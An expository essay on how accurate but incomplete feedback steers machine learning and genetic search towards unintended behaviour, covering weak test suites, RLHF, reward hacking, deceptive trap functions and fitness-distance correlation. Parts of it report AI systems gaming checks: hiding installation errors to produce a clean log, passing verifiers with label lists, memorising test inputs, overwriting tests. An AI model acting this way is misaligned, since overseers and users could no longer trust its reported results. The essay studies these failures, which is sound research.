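# When accurate but partial feedback steers learning away from intended behaviour

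## What accurate but partial feedback is, and how learning follows it

Accurate but partial feedback is correct about everything it addresses but does not settle whether some behaviours are good. In machine learning, training on scores moves a system in whatever direction raises the scores. If the feedback behind those scores is incomplete, training can move the system far from what its trainers wanted, even if every judgement it received was correct. Researchers have studied how this happens in evolutionary computation, which searches for solutions by imitating natural selection, and in the training of language models on human judgements and automated tests.

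HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming exercises that researchers use to test language models. Exercise 58 asks for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) prints the answer ChatGPT wrote. The function finds the common elements and sorts them, but then converts the sorted list to a set, a data type that does not keep order. It still passes the supplied tests because the common elements there are small numbers such as 2, 3 and 4, which happen to come back out of the set in increasing order. When both input lists are 6, 8, 1, the function returns the correct numbers out of order.

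Those test results were all true, since the function does return the correct output on the tested inputs. But they don't cover other inputs, and HumanEval has on average fewer than ten tests per exercise. When Liu and colleagues generated about eighty times as many, the measured pass rates of the models they tried fell by as much as 19 to 29 percent, depending on how many attempts a model had. Some models also changed rank. Stronger models still make this kind of mistake. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) gives an example of a function for splitting a sum of money among *n* people. It works on ordinary inputs, but for zero people it returns an empty list when the rules require an error.

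### Learning from scores

A policy is a rule a system learns that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the actions are the possible continuations. The intended policy is the behaviour the trainers want, whether or not they can state it in full. They train the system to increase the training reward, which is a number they can compute.

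That number can come from people. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in three steps. First, people rate or compare outputs from a starting model. Then a second model, the reward model, learns to imitate their ratings. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the first model so that its outputs score well with the reward model, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The number can also come from a program that runs tests or compares an answer with a key, in which case no human looks at the individual outputs.

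One common way to adjust the policy, group relative policy optimisation, samples several answers to the same question. It weights each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from that answer's reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the policy produces eight answers, and the two that pass get a reward of 1 while the rest get 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing answer gets a weight of about +1.73 and each failing answer about −0.58. The update makes the passing answers more likely and the failing ones less likely. If all eight pass, every weight is zero and nothing changes. The calculation doesn't include why an answer passed, so answers that pass for different reasons get the same weight.

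Evolutionary search is older and doesn't use a policy. It keeps a population of candidate solutions, often strings of zeros and ones, and scores each one. The program selects high scorers as parents, creates offspring by copying them with random changes or by joining part of one parent to part of another, and then scores the offspring in turn.

### Landscapes, attractors and basins

Both procedures use scores to move through a space of possibilities, which evolutionary computation calls a fitness landscape. *Visualizing Multimodality in Combinatorial Search Landscapes* (2025) defines a fitness landscape as a set of possible solutions, a function that scores them, and a rule for which solutions are neighbours, meaning which ones the search can reach from which in one step. For strings of bits, the usual neighbours are the strings that differ in one bit. Changing the neighbour rule can mean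 that a solution is no longer a peak, even if the scores stay the same.

A solution with no better neighbour is a local optimum. A search that only moves to the best neighbour will stop there, so the local optimum is an attractor, meaning a behaviour or set of behaviours where learning settles. The basin of an attractor is the set of starting points from which the search ends up in it. If LS(*x*) is the place where local search from *x* stops, the basin of the optimum *l* is B(*l*) = {*x* : LS(*x*) = *l*}. According to *Multi-objectivization Relaxes Multi-funnel Structures in Single-objective NK-landscapes* (2026), local search therefore finds the best solution only if it starts inside that solution's basin, which may be tiny.

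In the landscape for trained policies, each point is a policy, its height is its expected training reward, and its neighbours are the policies that one training update can reach. The analogy is inexact in places. For example, a policy can give a little probability to many behaviours at once, whereas a bit string is a single configuration.

### What "accurate" and "partial" mean

Let V stand for the true worth of each behaviour, which the trainers may be unable to write down. Feedback is a collection of statements about behaviours, such as "this function returns 2, 3 on this input" or "this answer is more polite than that one". It is accurate if all the statements are true. It is partial if some other assignment of worth, V′, fits the statements equally well but ranks at least two behaviours differently from V.

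Research on reward learning, which tries to infer from data the reward that people have in mind, has a similar concept. A reward is partially identifiable when several candidate rewards are equally plausible given the feedback. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) points out that even infinite data of the same kind may not remove this ambiguity, and that the ambiguity is harmless if every candidate reward leads to the same outcome. Both points also apply to the definition above. Adding five to every score, for example, doesn't change which behaviour is best, which is why the definition requires a different *ranking*.

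Whether a judgement counts as accurate depends on how widely one reads it. For the answer to exercise 58, "this function passed these tests" is true, but "this function is correct" is false. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), like most work on automated rewards, takes the wide reading, in which a pass means the function is correct, and so counts a passing but incorrect solution as a false positive. Whichever label one uses, training forces the wide reading on the feedback. A training reward must assign a number to every behaviour the policy produces, including those whose worth the feedback leaves open, so some default fills the gap, such as full marks for passing, zero for anything unmentioned, or a reward model's extrapolation. The resulting rewards can rank behaviours wrongly even when the feedback is true.

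Feedback can be partial in at least five ways.

- It judges single steps. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty automated rewards, describe reward models that score reasoning one step at a time; each step of a proof can be valid in a proof that never arrives at the theorem.
- It omits attributes. A score for news summaries may cover length and grammar and have no entry for truth.
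- It misses events. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse an assistant that installs software and can send error messages to a place where the user never sees them, so that a failed installation leaves a clean log.
- It states only necessary conditions. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, asked models for a rule that separates eastbound from westbound trains, such as "it carries a red car", and a bare list of which train goes where passes a check that looks only at the labels.
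- It covers only behaviours already tried. In RLHF people rate samples from the starting model, and the reward model then has to score answers of a kind nobody has rated.

The user's preference for the clean log is right about the log but wrong about the installation, so it counts as accurate only on the narrow reading. Casper and colleagues describe a similar case in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. Annotators watched the hand in flat images, where grasping the object looked the same as being between the object and the viewer, so the hand learned to place itself there instead.

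Partial feedback does not always do harm. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained the same small code model twice on the same 250 exercises, once with about three tests per exercise as the reward and once with about 105. The smaller test set gave 8.37 percentage points more reward, and inspection showed that close to half of the programs that passed it but failed the larger set were wrong. Yet on exercises kept out of training, the two models finished only 0.20 points apart. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and the main runs lasted 400 steps, so the result does not show that small test sets are harmless in general. It does show that gaps in the feedback are not enough to conclude that the policy went wrong.

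### Neighbouring problems

Random errors in feedback average out. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which the rewards on 40% of the questions were flipped, so that right answers lost marks and wrong ones gained them. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, still improved from under 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% with clean rewards. Another model collapsed at 30%, so the tolerance has limits. The error from a hole in a test suite doesn't average out, because the same wrong program passes and earns the reward every time the policy writes it.

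Biased judgement is also consistent, but it is inaccurate. An annotator might, for example, mark down sound answers from one political side. A better annotator would fix this, but feedback can be partial even when the annotator makes no mistakes.

Accurate but partial feedback can steer learning away from intended behaviour without the AI lying. In evolutionary computation, a scoring problem is called "deceptive" when true information about parts of solutions favours parts that the best solution lacks. The term implies no intent, since the solutions are bit strings. Lang and colleagues use "deception" for policies whose results look better than they are, but they distinguish this from deceptive alignment, the hypothetical case of an AI that feigns good behaviour while it plans a takeover.

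Goal misgeneralisation is harder to distinguish from partial feedback. The training rewards are correct, but the policy learns a goal that fails in new situations. For example, a policy trained in mazes where the exit is always green may learn to head for green things anywhere. In most cases, the two can be told apart by computing the training reward for the bad behaviour. If it is low, the reward was sound and the policy generalised badly; if it is high, the feedback was at fault.

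Reward hacking overlaps with this subject but is not the same thing. The term covers any case where training reward rises while performance on the intended task falls or fails to improve. Partial feedback is one cause. Another is tampering, such as a coding system overwriting its tests, which adding more tests would not have prevented. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures the overlap by giving coding agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests for each feature separately, then running hidden tests that combine the same features. The agents scored close to full marks on the visible tests. The gap between the two scores widened with the size of the program, and its 90th percentile grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which is too broad. Weaker models had larger gaps,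 and a model that tries to make its features work together and fails will also show a gap. Their clearest exploit, a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs, is different from a failed attempt of that kind.

### A misleading path and a misplaced optimum

Learning can end far from the intended policy for two reasons, and remedies for one do little for the other. The first is a misleading path, where the intended policy has the highest training reward but step-by-step improvement leads away from it. The second is a misplaced optimum, where some unintended policy scores at least as high as the intended one.

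A hypothetical customer-service program can illustrate a misleading path. For each customer, it chooses whether to look up the account, whether to ask a follow-up question and whether to tailor the reply. Its reward is the share of customers whose problem it solves, measured without error.

| Behaviour | Choices that differ from the intended policy | Training reward |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up the account, does nothing else (starting point) | 2 | 0.4 |
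| Sends a standard reply | 3 | 0.5 |
| Does all three (intended) | 0 | 0.9 |

Suppose the other two one-choice behaviours and all the two-choice ones score 0.2, since half-finished service annoys people. A search that changes one choice at a time starts with only the lookup in place, at 0.4. Adding a second choice would lower the score to 0.2, while dropping the lookup raises it to 0.5, so the search drops the lookup and stays there, further from the intended policy than it started. Of the eight possible combinations, the four with at least two choices in place lie in the basin of the intended policy, and the other four lie in the basin of the standard reply. Researchers in evolutionary computation call scorings like this trap functions. The reward was accurate for every behaviour the search tried, but it was partial because the search never tried the best one.

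A misplaced optimum can exist without a valley of lower reward between it and the intended behaviour. In a coding exercise, right answers and flawed answers that pass the supplied tests both earn a reward of 1, while answers that fail earn 0. A policy therefore earns an expected reward of 1 whether it always answers correctly, always gives the flawed answer that passes, or mixes the two. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) states that the reward equals the probability of acceptance, which is the probability of a right answer plus the probability of an accepted wrong one, so the reward depends only on their sum.

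One might expect training to be indifferent between the two, and it is not. Suppose the policy starts with 10% right answers, 30% flawed and 60% failing, has one adjustable number per kind of answer, and follows the exact gradient of expected reward. The number for each kind then rises at a rate equal to its current probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. Right and flawed answers have the same reward, so the commoner of the two gets the bigger push, becomes commoner still, and pulls ahead. Working the equations through gives this course:

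| Training reward | Right | Flawed | Failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 10.0% | 30.0% | 60.0% |
| 0.69 | 12.5% | 56.2% | 31.3% |
| 0.89 | 10.3% | 78.8% | 10.9% |
| 0.97 | 6.3% | 90.7% | 2.9% |
| 0.999 | 1.5% | 98.4% | 0.1% |

Right answers become slightly more frequent at first, which would reassure anyone checking early, but then almost disappear while the reward keeps rising. If the starting mix is instead 30% right and 10% flawed, the right answers take over. Moya and colleagues derive a general condition for the flawed share to grow. In this toy case, the condition is that flawed answers make up more than half of the accepted ones. Real models do not have a separate number for each kind of answer, so an update that favours one kind also affects others, and the full condition includes a term for this effect.

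The two cases call for different remedies. On a misleading path, more exploration helps, whether through a wider search, a better starting point or a few demonstrations of the full service, because the intended behaviour will earn a higher reward once the policy produces it. Under a misplaced optimum, more exploration may only turn up the flawed answer sooner, so the trainers have to add information. Helff and colleagues ran something close to this comparison with the trains, training two copies of a model in the same way except for the check. One check looked only at labels and so scored a list of names as highly as a rule. With that check, a gap opened between the reward and the model's success at finding rules, and kept widening. The other check renamed the trains first, which made a list of names useless. With that check, the gap stayed near zero, which shows that the model was able to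 find rules.

The two cases also differ in their final reward. A learner stuck on a misleading path scores below what the intended policy would earn, so a trainer who knows the attainable score can tell that something is missing. A trainer can't detect a misplaced optimum this way, because a learner at that optimum earns the maximum score.

### How far is far?

To claim that learning ends "far" from the intended policy one needs a measure of distance, and there are four serious candidates.

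The simplest measure of distance counts the choices that differ. For bit strings this is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings differ, which *Fitness landscape of the cellular automata majority problem* (2007) calls a natural choice for that landscape. The customer-service example used this measure. It works badly for programs, because the flawed answer to exercise 58 is only one needless conversion away from a correct one, and Liu and colleagues note that two pieces of code that look nothing alike can do exactly the same thing.

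A second measure compares answer probabilities, usually with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average of log(p/q) over the first policy's answers, where p and q are the probabilities that the first and second policies give to an answer. In the coding example, the policy that is always right has a divergence of log(1/0.1), about 2.3, from the starting policy. The policy that is always flawed is closer, with a divergence of log(1/0.3), about 1.2. RLHF commonly penalises drift from the starting policy using a divergence of this sort. If trainers added that penalty here, the best attainable policy would keep right and flawed answers at their original ratio of one to three. This would prevent the takeover shown in the table, but it would not make right answers more common than flawed ones.

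Distance can also mean a difference in outcomes, such as how many customers get help or whether the software is installed. This is the distance people care about, but measuring it requires the knowledge that partial feedback leaves out.

The last candidate is the number of training updates needed to get from one policy to the other. Of the candidates, it best describes what learning will do, but it is not a distance in the mathematical sense, because the number of updates can depend on the direction. Once the policy in the coding example gives only flawed answers, all its rewards are equal, so the gradient is zero and further updates cannot bring back the right answer.

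Different measures of distance can give different results for the same pair of policies. If a model replaces a rule about red cars with a list of train names, its output changes entirely, even though it still labels the given trains the same way. Whether policies with better scores are nearer the goal or further from it therefore depends on the choice of measure.

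## Deception in genetic search: true averages that point the wrong way

The number of positions that differ is a workable measure of distance between two strings of zeros and ones. Researchers were working with such strings when they first showed how true information can lead a search away from the best solution. They were studying the genetic algorithm, a form of evolutionary search that John Holland set out in 1975. The algorithm varies its strings by crossover, which swaps segments between pairs of strings, and by mutation, which flips an occasional bit.

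Holland analysed this process in terms of schemas. A schema is a pattern such as 1\*\*\*, in which a star accepts either value, and its order is the number of fixed positions. The schema 1\*\*\* covers eight of the sixteen four-bit strings, while 11\*\* covers four. Each string fits sixteen schemas, so its score is evidence about all sixteen. But in a random population of 100, about fifty strings fit 1\*\*\* and only about six are 1111, so the program gets good estimates for low-order schemas long before high-order ones.

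According to the building-block hypothesis, a genetic algorithm works because selection first spreads short, low-order schemas with high average scores, and crossover then joins them into longer ones. In *What Makes a Problem Hard for a Genetic Algorithm?*, Forrest and Mitchell (1993) describe the underlying heuristic, which is that good high-order schemas are likely to consist of good low-order ones.

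Bethke's 1980 dissertation examined when that expectation fails. It used Walsh functions to split a string's score into an overall average plus a contribution from each position, each pair of positions, each triple and so on. If the large contributions come from small groups of nearby positions, the problem should be easy. Bethke then chose the contributions so that some low-order schemas contained the best string but had poor averages. Goldberg later called such problems deceptive.

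### Two bits

In 1987 Goldberg described the smallest case, the two-bit minimal deceptive problem. Suppose 11 scores 10, 00 scores 9, 01 scores 5 and 10 scores 1. Strings that start with 0 average 7 and strings that start with 1 average 5.5, so the average for the first position favours 0, although the best string starts with 1. The average for the second position correctly favours 1, by 7.5 to 5. Both positions can't mislead at once, because if 0 had the higher average in each, adding the two inequalities would make 00 score higher than 11.

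Goldberg tracked the expected share of each string across generations and found that the algorithm usually reached the best string anyway. The scores above show why. The table is for a very large population in which strings are copied in proportion to their scores and offspring always take their first bit from one parent and their second from another.

| Generation | Ones in first position | Ones in second position |
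|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 44.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 66.3% |
| 3 | 45.6% | 71.8% |
| 4 | 50.5% | 77.6% |
| 6 | 67.7% | 90.5% |

The misleading average makes leading 1s less common for two generations. Meanwhile, 1s become more common in the second position. Among strings that end in 1, 11 scores 10 points and 01 scores 5, so the average for a leading 1 rises until it exceeds the average for a leading 0.

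The starting mix matters, however. If only 20% of the bits in each position are ones, the shares of ones fall to 8% and 17% after one generation, and 00 takes over. Goldberg found that the algorithm fails this way only if 00 scores at least as high as 01, as it does here, and is common at the start. If 01 scores higher than 00, the algorithm reaches 11 from any mix that contains all four strings.

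### The four-bit trap

Larger problems can mislead at every position. In a trap function, the score depends only on the number of ones, *u*. Yang, in *Adaptive Group Mutation for Tackling Deception in Genetic Search*, credits the idea to Ackley and gives the formula for strings of length *L*:

- f(*u*) = *a*(*z* − *u*)/*z* if *u* ≤ *z*
- f(*u*) = *b*(*u* − *z*)/(*L* − *z*) if *u* > *z*

Here *a* is the score of the all-zero string, *b* is the score of the all-one string, and *z* is the number of ones at which the score is lowest. With *L* = 4, *a* = 3, *b* = 4 and *z* = 3, strings with 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 ones score 3, 2, 1, 0 and 4.

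Of the eight strings that start with 0, one has no ones, three have one, three have two and one has three. Their average is (3 + 3×2 + 3×1 + 0)/8 = 1.5. The eight that start with 1 average (2 + 3×1 + 3×0 + 4)/8 = 1.125. Longer patterns work the same way:

| Positions fixed | All zeros | All ones | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0\*\*\*: 1.5 | 1\*\*\*: 1.125 | – |
| 2 | 00\*\*: 2 | 11\*\*: 1.25 | 01\*\*: 1 |
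| 3 | 000\*: 2.5 | 111\*: 2 | 001\*: 1.5; 011\*: 0.5 |
| 4 | 0000: 3 | 1111: 4 | 2, 1 or 0 |

Zeros have the highest average whichever positions are fixed, in all four comparisons of single positions, all six of pairs and all four of triples. Every average is true, but together they lead to 0000, the string farthest from the best one. Across all sixteen strings, score tends to rise with distance from the best string, with a correlation of 0.34. Whitley calls such a problem fully deceptive, and proved that the averages in one must lead to the complement of the best string.

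Deb and Goldberg (1994), in *Sufficient conditions for deceptive and easy binary functions*, worked out which scores produce this effect, starting with functions that depend only on the number of ones. Deb, Horn and Goldberg (1993), in *Multimodal Deceptive Functions*, restate the conditions. The main one, with zeros and ones exchanged to fit the example, is f(0) > f(*L*) + f(*L* − 1) − f(1). In the example, this gives 3 > 4 + 0 − 2. The condition means that the scores of 0000 and 0001 must add up to more than those of 1111 and 1110, so 000\* must have a higher average than 111\*. The score of 1111 could therefore rise to just under 5 without reversing any of the fourteen comparisons.

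Bethke's decomposition locates the information that the small patterns lack.

| Source of the score | 0000 | 1111 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 1.3125 | 1.3125 |
| Single positions | +0.75 | −0.75 |
| Pairs | +1.875 | +1.875 |
| Triples | −1.25 | +1.25 |
| All four together | +0.3125 | +0.3125 |
| Total | 3 | 4 |

The string 1111 is best only because of how its bits interact in groups of three. A program that evaluates positions singly or in pairs doesn't detect this, however accurate its evaluations are.

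The same thing can happen with a trainer. Suppose the customer-service program from the earlier example can also check back the next day, which gives it four habits to adopt or omit. A plain standard reply now earns 3 points, full service earns 4, and everything in between earns the trap's lower scores. A trainer watches all sixteen combinations equally often and reports honestly on one habit at a time. Replies that use the account average 1.125 points, and those that don't average 1.5. The other three habits have the same averages, so a program that follows these reports drops all four. It would do the same if the trainer reported on pairs or triples of habits. Only a report on full service as a whole would correct it.

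The trainer's feedback is partial in the sense defined earlier, because a different set of point values fits it equally well. If every combination were worth 2.0625 points minus 0.375 for each habit it includes, the single-habit averages would still be 1.5 and 1.125, and the plain reply would actually be best.

### Does deception make search hard?

The case that it does rests on four premises:

1. The algorithm compares small patterns before large ones, because it has more examples of them.
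2. The averages it compares are close to the averages over all strings.
3. It builds later strings from the patterns that win.
4. In a deceptive problem, the best string lacks some of the winning patterns.

If all four hold, the search should settle on the wrong string. The fourth is true by definition, but the other three describe how the algorithm behaves and can be false.

The four-bit trap is easy by itself, because a random population of 100 has a 99.8% chance of containing 1111. Researchers therefore join several deceptive functions end to end, so that no starting string is likely to have every block right. Yang joined ten copies of a three-bit function by Goldberg in which 111 scores 30, 000 scores 28 and all the smaller patterns favour zeros. With a population of 100 and a limit of 20,000 evaluations, a standard genetic algorithm found the best string in 31 of 100 runs at a mutation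 rate of about 0.003 per bit, and in 5 of 100 at a rate of 0.001.

Yang then added an operation that occasionally flips, all at once, every position on which at least 85% of the population agrees. Successes rose to 86 and 81. This is good evidence that deception had caused the failures, because flipping a whole block can turn 000 into 111. But the operation made little difference when mutation flipped an average of one position per string. So the harm from deception depends partly on settings unrelated to the scores, such as the mutation rate.

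Das and Whitley (1991) defended a much stronger claim, stated in their title, *The Only Challenging Problems Are Deceptive*. There is a simple argument for it. If a problem contains no deception and every comparison has a single winner, the value with the better average at each position is the one in the best string. A searcher can then find that string by comparing averages one position at a time, which takes twenty comparisons for a twenty-bit string.

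A problem without deception can still be hard, because the searcher has to measure those averages. Suppose one twenty-bit string scores 1 and the other 1,048,575 score 0. Any pattern that contains the best string has a higher average than its rivals, so the problem has no deception. But the better value at each position averages 1/524,288, and the worse one averages 0. A searcher can't detect that difference until it finds the best string, so the problem is about as hard as a search problem can be.

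Less extreme problems have a similar difficulty. In *Genetic Algorithms and the Variance of Fitness*, Goldberg and Rudnick treat the spread of scores within a schema as noise that can make an algorithm converge on the wrong string. Noise can also hide a misleading average. In ten joined four-bit traps, zeros have a true advantage of 0.375 at every position, but the other nine blocks add so much variation that, in a random population of 100, ones would score higher on average at about three positions in ten.

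### Averages over a biased sample

In *Deception Considered Harmful* (1992), Grefenstette attacked the second premise. The averages in a definition of deception run over all possible strings, but the algorithm works with averages over its current population, which selection has already shaped. In *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms*, Mitchell illustrates the difference with an example by Grefenstette and Baker. A string scores 2 if it starts with 111, 1 if it starts with 0, and 0 otherwise. Over all strings, those with a leading 0 average 1 and those with a leading 1 average only 0.5, so the problem contains deception.

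The problem is nevertheless easy. One round of selection removes all the strings that score 0, so every remaining string with a leading 1 starts with 111, and the average score of these strings is 2. They then double relative to the others in each generation. Without crossover and mutation, strings with a leading 1 fall from 50% of the population to 33%, return to 50%, and then rise to 67% and 80%. The average of 0.5 was true throughout, but it no longer affected selection after the first generation.

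In the four-bit trap, by contrast, the biased sample makes matters worse. Let *p* be the share of ones at each position, and assume that the positions vary independently. Changing a zero to a one costs 1 point unless the other three bits are all ones, in which case it gains 4. The expected gain is therefore

4*p*³ − (1 − *p*³) = 5*p*³ − 1.

At *p* = 0.5, the expected gain is 1.125 − 1.5 = −0.375. Under proportional copying and complete mixing, the share of ones then falls to 43% and 33% in the next two generations, and the advantage of zeros grows as it falls. But the expected gain turns positive once *p* passes about 0.585, so a population that starts with 60% ones moves towards 1111 under the same scores.

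The customer-service trainer's reports would change in the same way. If the program already used each of three habits in most of its replies, a true average would favour the fourth. A trainer who reports true averages can therefore give bad advice just because of the mix of behaviour they watched. Grefenstette's objection shows that averages over all strings are a poor guide to which way a particular search will go, though it doesn't show that deception is harmless.

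### Failures without deception

Forrest and Mitchell came to the subject through a puzzling result on Tanese's scoring functions. Tanese had built these functions on 32-bit strings by adding 32 Walsh terms of the same order, with signs chosen so that the best string was known in advance. Bethke's analysis implied that the low-order versions should be easy. But the genetic algorithm did badly on all of them, and worse than a simple hill climber that tries every one-bit change, takes the best and restarts from a random string when stuck.

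When Forrest and Mitchell repeated the experiment with terms of order 8, neither method found the best string in twenty runs. The genetic algorithm's best strings averaged 88.1% of the maximum score, and the hill climber's averaged 95.4%. Switching off crossover barely changed the genetic algorithm's result, which suggests that it had no building blocks to combine. When every term involves eight positions, all schemas with fewer than eight fixed positions have the same average, so small patterns give the search no direction, right or wrong.

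Goldberg suspected some hidden deception. Forrest and Mitchell proved that at least one winning schema in every comparison contains a best string, which rules out full deception. Whether the functions contain any deception depends on how one treats ties. They concluded that the functions are difficult mainly because 32 terms of eight positions each share 32 bits, so changing a bit to improve one term often damages others. To test this, they spread the same number of terms over 128 bits, which reduced the overlap. The genetic algorithm then found the best string in 19 of 20 runs and the hill climber in all 20.

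Royal Road functions provide a cleaner test, because their designers meant them to be easy. *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms* (Mitchell, Forrest and Holland, 1992) describes a function in which a 64-bit string earns points for each complete block of eight ones, and further points for completing adjacent pairs of blocks, groups of four and the whole string. No small pattern misleads the search, and crossover should be able to assemble the blocks. The algorithm needed 590 generations on average, but only 427 when the researchers removed the bonuses for pairs and groups of four, which they had included as stepping stones.

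The bonuses slowed the search through what the researchers call hitchhiking. A string with one complete block earned 8 points, but a string with two adjacent blocks earned 32. Copies of the higher-scoring string took over the population within a few generations, along with whatever zeros it had elsewhere, and other strings' progress on the remaining blocks disappeared. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to repair partial feedback by rewarding more intermediate steps, because the search slowed even though every added reward was for a feature of the best possible string.

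In *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, Mitchell, Holland and Forrest compared a genetic algorithm with three hill climbers on a version that gives points only for single blocks. One hill climber, which flips a random bit and keeps the change unless the score falls, took 6,179 evaluations on average, while the genetic algorithm took 61,334. The other two hill climbers never succeeded within 256,000. A block with seven ones earns no more than a block with none, so a climber that moves only when the score improves soon gets stuck, while one that accepts equal scores can keep moving.

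So the claim that only deceptive problems are challenging is false if "challenging" means hard for the algorithms people use. Yang's runs are good evidence for the weaker claim that deception can make search hard, and the arithmetic of the trap explains how.

### The definition that survives

Forrest and Mitchell objected to calling deceptive problems "GA-hard" and the rest "GA-easy", and recommended reserving those labels for how a genetic algorithm actually performs. In the narrower sense that remains, a scoring problem is deceptive if, for a given way of dividing solutions into parts and a given mix of solutions, the true average scores favour some parts that the best solution lacks. This does not determine whether a particular search will fail, and researchers usually have to run the search to find out.

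The division into parts can change the outcome even if the behaviours and scores stay the same. Suppose the customer-service program stores its first habit as on or off, and each of the others as "same as the first" or "different". Changing the first setting now switches all four habits together. A search that always moves to the best one-step neighbour reaches full service from 5 of the 16 starting points under the original encoding and from 11 under the new one. Finding such an encoding is normally as hard as solving the problem, but the example shows why Forrest and Mitchell attribute deception to a representation and not to the problem.

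Deception also depends on the search operators, crossover and mutation. *Genetic Algorithms and Walsh Functions* (Goldberg) extends the analysis of deception to include the damage these operators do to schemas. *Pareto Optimality, GA-easiness and Deception* (Louis and Rawlins) describes a function with two false peaks, one for strings with 1s only in the left half and the other for strings with 1s only in the right half. Adding a few more 1s to a string at either peak lowers its score, but crossing strings from the two peaks can produce the best string in a single step. On 40-bit strings with a fairly broad central peak, a genetic algorithm found the best string in 64% of runs, while the same program without crossover never found it, though there were only eleven runs of each. With a narrower peak, both versions failed every time.

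Forrest and Mitchell also complained that definitions of deception consider only the single best string. In Goldberg's three-bit function, a search that ends at 000 gets 28 points out of a possible 30, which is good enough for many purposes. It may not be good enough for a trainer, because the learned behaviour is the opposite of the intended one in every respect. The loss is small if the score measures everything the trainer values, but it could be large if the score leaves something out.

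Deception in this sense also differs from a misleading path, although the four-bit trap has both. If only the score of 1111 changes, from 4 to 10, strings that start with 1 average 1.875 against 1.5 for those that start with 0, 11\*\* averages 2.75 against 2 for 00\*\*, and 111\* averages 5 against 2.5 for 000\*. The group with ones has the higher average in all fourteen comparisons, so the deception is gone. A search that changes one bit at a time still ends at 0000 from 11 of the 16 starting points, because it compares only neighbouring strings, and the path from two ones to four passes through a score of 0. Work on robots often uses "deceptive" for misleading paths, as in a maze where heading towards the exit leads into a dead end.

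## Fitness-distance correlation: measuring whether better scores lie nearer the goal

Running the search is the sure way to find out whether a score leads to the best solution, but it can take a lot of computation. Jones and Forrest (1995), in *Fitness Distance Correlation as a Measure of Problem Difficulty for Genetic Algorithms*, proposed a faster check for problems whose best solution is already known. Fitness-distance correlation (FDC) is a single number, calculated from many solutions, that measures whether those with higher scores tend to lie nearer the best one.

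Fitness-distance correlation (FDC) draws on an older branch of AI, in which a program solving a sliding-tile puzzle uses a heuristic function to estimate how many moves remain between each position and the goal. Jones (1995), in *Evolutionary Algorithms, Fitness Landscapes and Search*, treated a fitness function as the same kind of estimate. An ideal score would rise with every step towards the best solution, and FDC measures how close a real score comes to this.

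### The formula and its reading

Take *n* solutions, and let *f*ᵢ be the score of each and *d*ᵢ its distance from the best solution, or from the nearest one if several tie. With means *f̄* and *d̄* and standard deviations *s*_F and *s*_D, the covariance and the correlation are

*c* = (1/*n*) Σ (*f*ᵢ − *f̄*)(*d*ᵢ − *d̄*)

*r* = *c* / (*s*_F · *s*_D)

The value of *r* lies between −1 and 1. If the search is trying to raise the score, a negative *r* is favourable, because scores then rise as distance falls. Jones and Forrest classify a problem as misleading if *r* is 0.15 or more and straightforward if *r* is −0.15 or less. Between those values, the researcher has to look at a scatter plot of score against distance, and a plot with no pattern means the problem is difficult. If low scores are better, the signs swap. The cut-offs are rules of thumb.

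The simplest case is a score that counts the 1s in a string. Each additional 1 adds a point and brings the string one step closer to the goal, so *r* is −1.

In the four-bit trap, strings with 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 ones score 3, 2, 1, 0 and 4, respectively. Over all sixteen strings, the mean score is 1.3125, the mean distance from 1111 is 2, and the mean of score times distance is 3. The covariance is 3 − 2.625 = 0.375. The standard deviations are 1.10 for score and 1 for distance, so *r* is about +0.34, well into the misleading range. Among the fifteen strings other than 1111, the score rises by exactly one point with each step away from 1111, so *r* is +1 when 1111 is excluded.

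If distance is the number of bits that differ from a single best string, the covariance between score and distance over all bit strings is a quarter of a sum over positions. Each position contributes the average score with the wrong bit minus the average with the right bit. In the trap, those averages are 1.5 and 1.125 at all four positions, so the covariance is again 4 × 0.375 / 4 = 0.375. The pairs and triples in Bethke's decomposition add nothing to the covariance and only increase the spread of scores, which moves *r* towards zero. FDC computed this way therefore summarises the single-position averages and misses whatever depends only on combinations of positions.

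### What the measure gets right

Jones and Forrest found that FDC classified easy deceptive problems as easy and difficult non-deceptive ones as difficult. This was an advance on deception, which fails as a guide in both of those cases. The scorings from the previous section illustrate the point:

| Scoring | *r* | Reading | What a search does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grefenstette and Baker's: 2 for a leading 111, 1 for a leading 0, otherwise 0 | −0.22 | Straightforward | The genetic algorithm recovers after one round of selection |
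| Royal Road, points for single blocks only | −0.18 | Straightforward, just | The genetic algorithm succeeds, but slowly |
| Goldberg's two-bit problem | −0.10 | Unclear | Usually succeeds, but fails if ones are rare at the start |
| One twenty-bit string scores 1, all others 0 | −0.004 | Unclear | No better than random guessing |
| Four-bit trap | +0.34 | Misleading | One-bit search ends at 0000 from 11 of 16 starting points |

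Grefenstette and Baker's scoring misleads only at the first position. The averages at the second and third positions favour the right bit by the same margin, and FDC adds all three together, so the two helpful positions outweigh the misleading one.

The measure also indicated when Gray coding would beat ordinary binary. In binary, going from 7 (0111) to 8 (1000) changes four bits, whereas a Gray code changes only one bit between successive numbers. Switching codes therefore changes the distances, and with them *r*, without changing the scores.

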